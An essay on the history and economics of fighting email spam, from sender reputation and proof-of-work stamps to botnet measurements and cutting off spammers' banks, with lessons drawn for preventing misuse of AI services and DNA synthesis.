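Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's figures for the rules' first year. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practices. Valimail sells authentication services, so it has an interest in the rules' success. The drop is in unauthenticated mail rather than spam, so it grows just as much when a spammer sets up DKIM as when an honest company does. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day before the rules, so 265 billion equals about 18 days of that blocking.

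### Machine-written spam

Neither authentication nor the complaint limit depends on how well a message is written, so both should still work when a language model writes it. Josten and Weis's experiment supports this, because SpamAssassin caught most of their machine-rewritten messages when it could also check the original headers. The result probably overstates how much headers help, since these came from old spam that SpamAssassin had already caught, and a spammer today would use a domain with a better reputation. SiliconANGLE also reported Google's claim that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google made the claim almost a year after ChatGPT's release but gave no separate figure for machine-written messages.

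Language models are more likely to weaken sender evidence by making small campaigns worthwhile. Reputation scores require many messages and reports. If one recipient in fifty reports a message, an account that sends 50,000 copies collects about 1,000 reports, while an account that sends 50 tailored messages collects about one. For most products, tailored messages used to take too long to write to be worthwhile, but language models remove much of that obstacle. Spammers still need a supply of accounts with good reputations, so the price of accounts matters even more than before.

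### The cost to small mail servers

Reputation systems favour organisations that handle a lot of mail. In Singaraju's study, a small organisation gathered reputations for about 105,000 addresses in a year, while an email service provider gathered 12 million. A small provider therefore knows nothing about most of the senders it encounters. Small senders are also at a disadvantage, because even large providers have little information about them. New domains look suspicious partly because many belong to spammers who will abandon them within weeks.

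Lopp argues that this has made it impossible to run an independent mail server successfully. One spammer at a neighbouring address, or one hijacked account, can get the server blocked, and some large providers accept its mail and then delete it without telling anyone. Lopp estimates that five companies now serve over 90% of email users. "Impossible" is too strong, since some people still run their own servers, and the essay offers few measurements. But Lopp's former employer had to hire full-time staff to maintain good relations with internet providers and blocklist operators, which someone running a server at home can't do.

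Google could have helped by publishing its scores. Taylor wanted a third party to offer something similar to everyone, and Buchheit hoped Google would release its data. Justin Mason of SpamAssassin replied to Buchheit's post that its developers would love to use the data, since the only public reputation data came from the old blocklists. But spammers could have used published scores to find domains that still had good reputations. Taylor and his colleagues wouldn't even sort a user's spam folder by score, because spammers regularly sent test messages to their own accounts.

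### Judging the accounts behind AI requests

Requests to a chatbot usually come from an account, though they have no sending domain. Like Gmail's scores for senders, the account checks at OpenAI and Anthropic use evidence beyond a single message's wording, which is easy to change. In some ways an AI company is better placed than an email provider. It controls signups, keeps the records and can change the model at any time, whereas an email provider has to accept mail from strangers' servers. Hearn thought this kind of central control made fighting abuse "a million times easier". Developers lose it when they publish a model for anyone to download.

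AI companies, however, have worse evidence about which accounts are abusive. Gmail relied most on reports from people who had received the spam, but nobody complains about a successful jailbreak, and its eventual victims may never know that a chatbot was involved. Taylor and his colleagues had a similar difficulty scoring Gmail's own users as senders, because Google didn't always learn how the recipients' providers had classified their messages. An AI company therefore has to rely mainly on its own classifiers and reviewers, without the corrections from recipients that Google considered more reliable.

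False warnings can then build up. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless biology questions. A researcher who asks 50 a day collects about 15 false warnings a month, and a student who asks one a day collects fewer than one. A company that bans accounts after a fixed number of warnings would mostly ban its busiest users. Gmail avoided this by scoring senders on the percentage of their mail that was bad rather than the number of bad messages. But with a percentage, an attacker can hide a few harmful requests among hundreds of harmless ones, as spammers once padded their messages with innocent words. For the most dangerous topics, a company probably has to review individual warnings, even if the account's record is otherwise good.

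Bad reputations could spread between AI accounts as they did between links and domains. If a company bans one account, it can examine others that share its phone number, payment card, network address or an unusual prompt. An attacker who wants to return undetected then has to replace every shared detail. But students at one university may share a network address, and thousands of people may reach a model through one business's account. Banning that business would also cut off its harmless users, as blocklists did when they blocked shared mail servers.

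The price of a new account is less of an obstacle to people misusing AI models than it was to spammers. Phone checks kept the price of a Gmail account at about ten cents, which mattered to someone who needed 10,000 accounts but would hardly matter to someone who needed five. Asking for an identity document may deter a person planning a serious crime more than any fee ordinary users could afford, because that person would risk being identified. But it also makes verified accounts worth stealing or renting, and Gmail's history suggests that some attackers would do that.

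OpenAI already limits its most sensitive cybersecurity and biology features to vetted users. This resembles Gmail's automatic acceptance of eBay's mail, but eBay earned this through recipients' reactions to its messages. An AI company has to decide before seeing how a person uses the features, so it is likely to rely on employers and credentials. Researchers outside well-known institutions could then have the same trouble as owners of small mail servers, because both lack a record that a large company recognises.

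All of this requires information about people who have done nothing wrong. Hearn stresses that a reputation system needs to process good mail as well as spam to correct its mistakes. Similarly, an AI company can't work out what share of an account's requests is harmful without checking the harmless ones, and it can't connect requests made weeks apart unless it keeps some record of them. Anthropic's 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5 is one example. Storing only the classifier's scores would protect users better than storing their conversations, but the company couldn't search old conversations for a jailbreak it had just discovered.

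Governments may also want the information. Hearn notes that many countries require identification to get a SIM card, so a phone check can let a government identify the owner of an anonymous account. In 2013, a few months after Google declared victory over the account thieves, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that American and British intelligence agencies had been tapping the security system Hearn's team had built to stop the thieves.

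## Proof of work and postage for email

Google made bulk sign-ups unprofitable by raising the price of a Gmail account to about ten cents. Other people wanted to charge for each message, and some, including Bill Gates, suggested about one cent. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) gives the going rate for sending spam in 2004 as about 0.005 cents per message, or $50 for a million. Postage of one cent would add $10,000 to the cost of sending a million messages, while someone who sends 20 emails a day would pay 20 cents a day.

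In the slides for a talk on their paper, Laurie and Clayton estimated that even a charge of one cent per email would come to $91 billion a year. Proof of work makes senders spend computing time instead of money. Before sending a message, the sender's computer has to do a calculation that is slow to perform and quick to check.

### Dwork and Naor's scheme

The idea came from Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp, so they proposed that the sender calculate

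y = f(h(m, t, d))

where m is the message, t is the time and d is the recipient's address. The function h turns these into a short fingerprint, and f is the slow calculation. The sender transmits y along with the message and the time. The recipient's mail program checks y and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is too far from the present. Because the fingerprint depends on the address, a spammer has to repeat the calculation for every recipient.

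Calculating the function f in bulk must also not reduce the work needed for each calculation. Dwork and Naor's simplest choice was a kind of square root, a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. If the prime is 103 and the remainder is 68, one answer is 45, because 45² is 2,025, which is 19 × 103 + 68. Finding an answer takes about a thousand multiplications with primes of the length they recommended, and checking it takes one. Other functions allowed a wider gap between calculating and checking, such as ten seconds to calculate and a hundredth of a second to check.

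Dwork and Naor saw that this would require far too much computation for wanted bulk mail, such as a conference announcement. They therefore gave some of their functions a secret shortcut, which a central authority would hold and use to stamp bulk mail quickly for a fee. Recipients could also exempt frequent correspondents and mailing lists from the calculation. The full scheme required every email user to accept the prices set by one authority.

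### Hashcash

Adam Back, who didn't know of this work, found a method that needed no authority. He announced a working program in *hash cash postage implementation* (Back, 1997). *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler version.

The sender's program writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the date and a number, then calculates the line's hash, a fixed-length string of ones and zeros that looks random. If the hash begins with enough zeros, the line is a valid stamp. Otherwise the program changes the number and tries again, because nobody knows a faster way to find a valid stamp. The recipient's program calculates the hash once, counts the zeros, and checks the address and date. It also keeps a list of the stamps it has accepted, so that nobody can use one twice, and deletes them once they expire.

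Each bit of the hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a stamp with k leading zeros takes 2ᵏ attempts on average. Back's computer managed 7,218 hashes a second, which gives these limits:

| Leading zeros | Expected hashes | Time per message | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 9 seconds | 9,516 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 145 seconds | 595 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 39 minutes | 37 |

At 20 zeros, stamping a million messages would take that computer more than four and a half years. Back predicted that a 20-bit stamp would put spammers out of business "overnight".

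But a computer a hundred times faster than Back's could send almost 60,000 messages a day with 20-bit stamps. Requiring seven more zero bits would reduce that to fewer than 500, but Back's computer would then need more than five hours per message. Dwork and others later designed puzzles that depended on memory speed, which varies less than processor speed. Even with these, the fastest machines were about four times as fast as the slowest.

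### Looking for a price that works

Laurie and Clayton asked how long the calculation would have to take. They worked out from industry estimates for June 2004 that people sent about 25 billion legitimate emails and 47 billion spams a day. After leaving out mailing lists, they estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day. They then considered two kinds of spammer.

One kind of spammer buys computers. Each computer costs about $1 a day to run, including its purchase price, and the spammer wants to make $1 a day in profit from it. At 0.005 cents per message, each computer must send 40,000 messages a day, so a calculation of just over two seconds per message would be enough to prevent that profit. But if stamps made spam scarce, spammers could charge more. They had once charged 0.1 cents per message, and at that price each computer would need to send only 2,000 messages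 a day.

Advertisers could probably afford it. If 0.003% of recipients bought something, the advertiser would spend about $33 on spam for each sale. A mortgage lead was worth $50, and some sellers charged $59.95 for fake medicines that cost $2.50 to make.

The other kind of spammer steals computing time. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked machines and that the aim was to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate mail. Each machine could then send only 250 messages a day. If a machine only calculated stamps for other computers, its owner might never notice.

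| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks computers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit per machine | 2,000 | 250 |
| Calculation per message | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with average honest use | 33 times, or 8 if spammers use faster machines | About 4 times |

Those gaps are too small because some honest people send much more than the average. Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Of these customers, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 messages, but 1.56% sent more than four times the average and 0.62% sent more than eight times. Hourly limits would have delayed more honest customers, because many people switch on a computer just before they use it, while a spammer's machine can calculate stamps all night. The looser hourly limit would have held up 5% of customers and the stricter one 13%.

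The result partly depends on how much spam is acceptable. The best filters of the time already kept spam down to about 6% of legitimate mail. If that were good enough, the calculation would take about 58 seconds, which would limit each hijacked machine to 1,500 messages a day and inconvenience fewer people. But then everyone would have to change their email software to get what a good filter already provided.

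Back objected that they had ignored schemes that require proof of work only for first contact. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), a mailing-list post, that they had wanted to test proof of work alone, and that such schemes added many complications. Back had a point, since even the 1992 proposal exempted frequent correspondents. If only one email in ten went to a stranger, the average machine would need six stamps a day instead of 60. But the exemption is safe only if spammers can't forge a friend's address, and few domains used sender authentication in 2004. A spammer who had hijacked someone's computer could also write to that person's friends without stamps.

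### A price that depends on reputation

Another answer was to require more computation from some senders than from others. In *Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006), a new sender has to compute for 350 seconds per message. After 14 messages with no spam detected, the requirement drops to 10 seconds. If a filter flags a message as spam, the requirement returns to 350 seconds for the next 14 messages.

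Liu and Camp simulated this with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of good mail. Spammers' machines spent an average of 349 seconds on each message, and honest senders' machines spent 52. At those rates, a spammer's machine could send about 250 messages a day and an honest sender's more than 1,600. The honest average is well above 10 seconds because each false positive affects 14 later messages, so honest senders have to do the longer computation for about one message in eight.

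The scheme could deter spammers with a worse filter than the one Liu and Camp assumed. If the filter recognised only one spam in five, a spammer would still nearly always have a recent flag, and would spend more than 330 seconds computing per message on average. The scheme is much more sensitive to false positives. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of good mail, honest senders would have to do the longer computation for about half their messages. The filter Liu and Camp assumed would also have removed most spam without proof of work. Letting through 1% of 47 billion spams would leave 470 million, equal to about 2% of the volume of legitimate mail.

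John Levine, who writes about email policy, raised a different objection in CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email*. Spammers would adapt by looking up which of their hijacked machines had good reputations and sending from those. He also reported that Dwork agreed hijacked machines had made proof of work unusable.

Under Liu and Camp's rule, though, a good reputation would not help a spammer much. A filter that caught 99% of spam would usually flag the first spam message, and even one that caught one in five would allow only about five messages with little computation per machine. It is harder to answer Levine's point about the machine's owner, who would suddenly have to wait six minutes to send an email. Levine also pointed out in the comments that an internet provider could slow its own customers' mail with a timer. If the provider already knows which senders to slow down,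 the calculation adds little.

Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed requiring proof of work only for messages that a filter had already flagged as suspicious, without a reputation system. This would spare most honest senders the work, but it too relies on the filter to determine who must do it.

### Refundable deposits

With real money, the recipient can give the payment back. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed that each person set a deposit for messages from strangers. After reading a message, the recipient either keeps the deposit or returns it. A sender then writes only if

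s > c + pφ

where s is what the message is worth to the sender if someone reads it, c is the cost of sending it, φ is the deposit and p is the chance of losing it. If the deposit is $1, an old friend who has a 1% chance of losing it faces an expected cost of one cent. A spammer with a 90% chance faces 90 cents. The charge therefore depends on whether people want the message, whereas a flat fee costs both senders the same.

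Loder and colleagues showed that deposits could sometimes do better than a filter that never makes mistakes. Suppose reading an advertisement takes time that the recipient values at 5 cents, but is worth 40 cents to the advertiser. A perfect filter would block it, but if the advertiser pays a 10-cent deposit that the recipient keeps, both gain. However, recipients might set their deposits too high and miss messages worth having.

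Levine thought the practical problems were overwhelming. *Attention Bonds* (2008), a post on Levine's blog, predicts that swindlers would trick people into writing to them and keep the deposits, or set up fake banks to guarantee deposits they would never pay. At the time, PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day. Levine estimated that deposits on just one email in a hundred would require about a thousand times as many transactions. A deposit of a couple of dollars would be a large part of a week's spending money for someone writing from an internet café in Ghana or Nepal. The system would also need to identify the real sender of each message, and if it could do that, providers could use reputation scores instead.

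Hearn suggested a cheaper arrangement in which a sender pays once to create an identity. The sender would give up some bitcoin and use the record of that payment as a credential, without revealing a name. The sender could then use the credential to send any amount of mail while it built up a reputation. Losing a credential would hurt a spammer who needed thousands much more than an honest company that needed one. But a thief could still steal an honest company's credential.

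### Certified mail

One form of paid email reached a large provider in 2006, when AOL began using Goodmail, a company that approved commercial senders and charged them for each message. According to *Goodmail, One Year Later* (Seltzer, 2007), approved messages bypassed AOL's standard spam filters and appeared in the inbox with a special mark. BetaNews' *AOL in Spat Over Certified E-Mail 'Tax'* (2006) put the fee at a quarter of a cent to one cent. Multichannel Merchant quoted a supporter who expected the fee to make companies clean up their mailing lists.

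Nearly 60 groups and individuals opposed the plan, including Oxfam America and the Democratic National Committee. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that even local bowling leagues might have to pay to reach their members. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Debate Rages Over Plan to Let Charities' Messages Bypass Spam Filters* that Goodmail offered to charge charities one twenty-fifth of a cent per message, and that AOL offered to pay for them to join other accreditation services. At that price, a million messages would cost a charity $400, compared with at least $2,500 for a company.

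Goodmail charged senders for delivery and kept spammers out by vetting senders. Spammers could still send unapproved mail for free, so Goodmail did not make spam more expensive. The vetting took a lot of labour, and in CircleID's *How Bad is Goodmail*, Levine estimated that a sender would spend about $10,000 to get started, which few small organisations could justify.

A competing service, Bonded Sender, used deposits. In *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam*, Joseph and Thevaranjan (2008) explain that a bonded sender leaves money with an intermediary and loses it if recipients complain. Unlike postage, this system takes recipients' opinions into account. It also needs only one company to hold the money, so it avoids most of the payments that worried Levine.

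### Why email stayed free

Hashcash had a small use as evidence that a message was legitimate. According to the Hashcash manual page in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, its main use was to help people's mail get past content filters and blocklists. A filter could give a stamped message a better score without rejecting unstamped messages.

Compulsory stamps would have worked only if almost everyone had adopted them at once. If 1% of senders use stamps, a recipient who requires them loses 99% of their good mail. Senders have little reason to use stamps if hardly any recipients require them. *Hashcash*, a section of the manual for a free GNU mail program, says that the scheme depends on support from the people you write to. In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Liu conceded that the reputation model also assumed universal adoption, which is extremely rare in practice.

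Microsoft's Penny Black project used a trusted central server to issue and check a ticket for each message. But Liu pointed out that the server's operator might learn who was writing to whom, which Microsoft's competitors were unlikely to accept.

Mailing lists were another obstacle. Laurie and Clayton estimated that lists accounted for about 40% of legitimate email. At 346 seconds per recipient, one message to a list of 10,000 people would take 40 days of computing. The only practical solution was for the author to make one stamp for the list, and for subscribers to accept whatever the list sent. Each subscriber's software would then need to know which lists to trust.

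One of Hearn's objections was that charging for email "confuses bulk mail with spam". Companies such as Facebook send enormous numbers of messages that people want. A uniform charge per message costs an honest newsletter as much as a spammer with the same number of recipients, and a spammer who uses other people's computers pays less. Hearn also thought it would be a loss if a stranger in rural China could no longer write to anyone in the world for free.

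### Usage fees and stolen keys in AI services

AI companies already charge for most heavy use, and each can change its prices without persuading thousands of independent servers to adopt a charge. But a usage fee depends on volume, so a software company that sends millions of harmless requests pays far more than someone who wants a few answers about making a weapon. Raising the price would drive away many honest customers before it stopped that person. A higher price might do more to stop someone running an automated search for a jailbreak, depending on how many attempts the search takes.

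Rate limits, which cap how much an account can use the service in a given period, have the same weakness. Laurie and Clayton needed a limit above what honest people send and below what a spammer needs, but found that the gap between the two was too small. For harmful requests, there may be no gap. A limit of 100 requests a day would frustrate a busy programmer but still allow someone seeking harmful information to ask 3,000 questions a month.

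Developers can give new accounts low limits and raise them as customers pay their bills, much as Liu and Camp's scheme required less work from senders with a clean record. But paying bills shows only that a customer has money. Developers still need classifiers to tell whether the requests were harmless, and false positives would slow down honest customers as they did honest senders in Liu and Camp's simulation.

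Thieves can also get around fees and limits by using someone else's account. Programs usually connect to an AI service with a key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. In February 2025 Microsoft described a group that had collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services, and resold access to people who made forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities. The customers supplied the resources, as the owners of hijacked computers do, so a higher price would have increased the customers' losses rather than the thieves' costs.

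A customer whose key is stolen receives a bill, and being charged for thousands of unfamiliar requests is a good reason to complain. The owner of a hijacked computer, by contrast, might never have noticed it calculating stamps. The customer's complaint alerts the AI company to the theft, whereas the company rarely gets outside reports of jailbreaks. Spending caps and alerts about unusual use can catch the theft sooner. They work best against people who resell access, because resellers run up large bills. Someone who uses a stolen key to ask ten questions may add only a few cents, which the owner will probably overlook.

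## Cutting off the income of spammers

Graham thought filters could end spam by making it unprofitable, without anyone having to pay for email. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002) he reasoned that blocking 95% of spam would cut spammers' revenue to a twentieth, and blocking 99.5% would cut it to a two-hundredth. One spammer had told a newspaper that he charged $22,000 to send an advertisement to 250 million addresses. If filters reduced responses a hundredfold, that mailing would be worth only $220, which Graham doubted would cover the spammer's costs.

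Graham saw that this could fail if the 15 or so people in a million who responded to spam still saw it, because spammers would then go on mailing everyone. Those people were probably the least likely to train a filter. He therefore urged AOL and Microsoft to give new users a filter already trained on everybody's mail.

### A spammer's profit per message

Graham's argument depends on how this sum changes when a provider adds a filter:

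profit per message = d × r × m − c

Here d is the share of messages that reach an inbox, r is the chance that a message in an inbox leads to a sale, m is the spammer's margin on a sale, and c is the cost of sending a message.

Suppose 15 in every million people who receive a message buy something, and the spammer makes $20 from each. A million messages then bring in $300 with no filter and $15 with a filter that blocks 95% of them. The table compares a spammer who pays $88 to send a million messages, the rate in Graham's example, with a botnet owner who pays $5.

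| Cost of sending a million messages | Profit with no filter | Profit when a filter blocks 95% |
|---|---|---|
| $88 | $212 | –$73 |
| $5 | $295 | $10 |

The first spammer gives up. The botnet owner still makes a little money on every million messages, but now has to send about 30 million to earn what one million used to bring in. So the same filter can drive some spammers out of business and make others send far more.

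Filters affect the other terms less directly. They may lower r, if disguising a sales pitch makes it less persuasive, and they raise c when spammers need new domains and addresses, as postage would have done. They don't change m. The share d is an average, and Graham worried that it might stay high for the few people who buy.

### What the Storm botnet earned

In 2008, researchers in California measured these quantities for Storm, one of the largest botnets of the time. Storm's operators used some hijacked computers to relay instructions to others, which sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, and Storm began using them as relays. In the instructions that passed through these machines, the researchers replaced links to an online pharmacy with links to their own copy of the site. They sent no extra spam, and their copy showed an error at checkout, before visitors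 could enter a card number.

They followed 469 million messages in all. Most advertised the pharmacy, over 26 days in March and April.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on Storm's lists | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

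More than three-quarters of the messages failed before any filter could examine their content, because the address didn't exist or the server refused the connection. The researchers couldn't count how many of the rest reached an inbox, since every provider filters differently, but they also had Storm send spam to test accounts. About 7 in 100,000 pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail, about 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail.

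The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. Hiring someone to send a million messages cost about $80 at the time. The pharmacy would also have kept about half the revenue, so an advertiser who hired a spammer at that price would have lost about $76 per million messages.

Storm's operators kept sending anyway. The researchers suspected that the operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, in which case their main expense would be the programmers who maintained the botnet. The eight relays handled roughly 1.5% of Storm's traffic, which suggests sales of about $7,000 a day for the whole campaign, or $3.5 million a year if it ran without a break. Those estimates rest on 28 orders, and the researchers warned against applying their rates to other spam.

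One order for every 12.4 million messages is about 1/190 of Graham's 15 responses per million. The two figures come from different kinds of evidence, but sales seem to have fallen about as far as he thought necessary. As in the table of invented figures above, spamming for hire was no longer profitable, at least for this product, but the owner of a botnet could still make a living.

Storm also sent messages to recruit computers into its botnet, and this needed no shop or payment. The messages offered an electronic postcard that would have infected the computer of anyone who opened it. The researchers replaced the postcard with a harmless program, and 541 people ran it, about one for every 230,000 messages. That is more than fifty times the rate at which people tried to buy from the pharmacy.

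### The shutdown of McColo

Later that year, defenders targeted the botnets' equipment. On 11 November 2008, McColo, a Californian company that rented out servers, lost its internet connection. The controllers of six major botnets ran on its machines, according to a summary of Clayton's research posted on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

Spamhaus saw about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam. Other organisations reported declines of 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thought the lowest figures came from people who counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. Microsoft's *Major spam operation goes offline, spam plummets* reports that mail arriving at the company's servers fell by 40% in one day, while the amount it delivered to users stayed about the same. Evidently, Microsoft would have blocked most of the missing spam anyway.

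Richard Clayton, who had worked on the proof-of-work estimates, examined a British internet provider's mail in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* He confirmed the drop in spam but found that it disproportionately affected some improvised ways of detecting spam. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) adds that some methods became less effective. A filter's catch rate can fall even if the filter doesn't change. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 spams and blocks all of the 700 that are easy to recognise and half of the 300 that are harder. Its catch rate is 85%. If the easy spam disappears, the rate drops to 50%, though users still see the same 150 messages.

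The shutdown reduced the load on mail servers more than it reduced the spam readers saw, and the effect didn't last. McColo reconnected for a few hours through another company, Telia, and its botnets immediately resumed sending. Telia then cut it off, but by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the shutdown, spam had returned to its earlier level, according to figures from Google's Postini division in *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking* (Hines, 2009). *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that volume recovered fully, although it had dropped in 87% of the regions that sent spam.

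### From the message to the bank

A more lasting measure would have to remove something that spammers couldn't replace so quickly. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who helped look for such a measure, had been reading about the war on drugs. In USENIX's *Interview with Stefan Savage*, he explains that efforts to reduce the drug supply had failed because officials didn't understand how the trade distributed its goods. He thought the computer security field had the same problem with spam.

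In 2011 Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Savage and colleagues published *Click Trajectories*, a study of the whole spam trade. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the advertised sites, and identified 45 sales programmes behind the sites that sold drugs, counterfeit luxury goods or pirated software. Each programme ran the shop, took the payments, shipped the goods and paid spammers a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale.

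One order shows how many businesses took part in a spam sale. On 27 October a botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra. It linked to a domain registered nine days earlier with a Russian company. A machine in China directed the buyer's browser to the shop's server in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

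The researchers attempted 120 purchases. Card issuers authorised 76 of them, and 56 went through. All but seven of those 56 orders arrived. Only 13 banks handled the payments for the shops.

| What a shop needed | Share of the spam that depended on the largest supplier | How easily a shop could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A company to register its domains | Almost 40% | About 900 accredited companies, and domains for under $1 in bulk |
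| A company to host its website | Just over 10% | Thousands of companies, some of which ignored complaints and charged as little as $30 a month |
| A bank to accept card payments | Over 60% | Days or weeks of checks, plus set-up fees and money the bank held back |

Three banks served the shops behind more than 95% of this spam. Few of the thousands of other banks would knowingly take on such risky customers. Over the next four months, many of the programmes changed banks, but the researchers found only one bank they hadn't seen before.

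Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks on a blacklist. Investigators could find a shop's new bank with one test purchase, faster than the shop could open another account. By contrast, spammers could evade blocklists of mail servers by changing addresses faster than defenders could list them.

The 95% figure is a share of spam advertising, so it doesn't show how sales were divided among the banks. It also covers only three kinds of goods, and about 38% of the links the researchers collected led to shops selling them. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the Norwegian owner of a Latvian bank in the study had already dropped the customer concerned. But it warned that closing these accounts wouldn't end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam didn't sell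 anything directly.

### What happened when Visa and the brand owners acted

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules by classing online pharmacies as high-risk merchants, requiring banks that signed new ones to have at least $100 million in capital, and raising its fines. Companies whose products the shops were counterfeiting also began making test purchases. The card network then identified the merchant's bank and told it to deal with the merchant or face a penalty.

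For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tried to buy from 40 programmes over two years and succeeded 429 times. They also obtained records of about 170 of the brand owners' complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account complained about disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

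| Account that went out of use | Number | Next sale through the same bank | Next sale through another bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Drugs, after a complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. This was expensive because a bank usually held back about 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months and could keep it if there was trouble. The loss could exceed $1 million. But complaints against drug sellers did not make their sales any more likely to stop. Complaints against software sellers seem to have had an effect, though the numbers are small, and some shops may have refused to sell only because they recognised the researchers.

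The difference probably came from how thoroughly the brand owners complained. One large software company complained about every programme and then about every new account a programme opened, so a bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble almost at once. In November 2011 a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software). Two programmes kept their banks by removing that company's products and still selling everyone else's, because only a brand's owner could complain about it. Even so, a week after the first post, someone posted on one of these forums that all the programmes had closed.

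The drug trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less complete. Its sellers now had to filter their buyers too, turning away investigators without losing customers. Fourteen programmes telephoned buyers before charging them. Others asked for a driving licence or a prescription, and some refused cards from particular banks. These checks also had false positives. After one programme began demanding photo identification, one of its spammers complained that only about 10% of orders were being completed.

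Sellers also lied to the card networks about what they sold. In 2010 they labelled nearly 90% of drug sales correctly, but by mid-2012 they labelled almost 70% as something else, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through a car rental agency in Spain. Some sellers tried PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without much success, because ordinary shoppers preferred to pay by card.

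A test purchase cost the defenders a few tens of dollars and could close an account that the seller needed weeks to replace. McCoy and colleagues concluded that this method worked best when somebody pursued every programme relentlessly, and that closing accounts "here and there" only raised the sellers' costs.

### Whether filters killed spam

Graham's forecast was wrong about how much spam would be sent. Laurie and Clayton's figures imply that spam made up about 65% of email in 2004, and Symantec reported the same share for May 2007. The security company Kaspersky put it at about 47% in 2024. Because legitimate email has grown, the number of spam messages may not have fallen even though their share has. Gmail alone blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023, almost a third of the number that Laurie and Clayton estimated for the whole world in 2004.

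Graham was right, however, that filters would at least reduce the amount of spam people saw, even if they didn't end it. His arithmetic was also sound for spammers who paid market rates to send their email, but not for those who sent it from other people's computers.

It also assumed that spammers would go on selling things. A thief who takes $5,000 from one victim makes as much as a shop that earns $100 on each of fifty sales. Fraud and account theft can therefore survive filters that would ruin a pharmacy. Stolen accounts are especially valuable because they also raise the response rate. In a 2006 experiment at Indiana University, 16% of students gave their passwords to a site after a phishing message from a stranger, and 72% did so when the message seemed to come from a friend.

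The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in roughly $200 million a year worldwide. Society therefore lost about $100 for every dollar of revenue. Spammers had no reason to care about this loss, but because of it, defenders can justify spending much more to stop a sale than the sale is worth to the spammer.

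### What could play the bank's part in AI misuse

The most useful place to stop spam sales turned out to be the bank that processed the payments, even though it never handled the email. AI companies could look for a similar place to intervene by asking what people who misuse a model need besides its answers.

Some people who misuse AI need customers. Those who resold stolen access to AI services, whom Microsoft described in 2025, had to advertise and collect payments, so test purchases could expose their accounts and payment services. Researchers used test purchases to study the sale of fake Twitter accounts. They spent about $5,000 on 120,000 accounts from 27 sellers and worked with Twitter to find others that had been registered in the same way. Immediately after Twitter suspended the accounts, 90% of newly bought ones were suspended by the time they arrived. Two weeks later the share was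 50%, so the sellers were adapting. Google (2015) reports that a similar study of the trade in bulk accounts helped it make Google accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market.

A person who wants to make a biological weapon doesn't need customers, but may need materials, such as DNA made to order by a company. The company can compare the order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who placed it. These checks would still work if a jailbreak defeated every safeguard on the model, and they would also cover people who had never used a chatbot.

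DNA sellers resemble the banks in some respects. A buyer can't replace a specialised supplier as easily as a spammer can replace a web address, and test orders could show which companies fail to screen. But Visa could fine any bank in its network, and no private organisation has that power over DNA companies. Members of an industry group have screened orders since 2009, but a company that doesn't screen saves money and may attract the customers that others refuse, just as a few banks earned high fees from merchants that most banks avoided.

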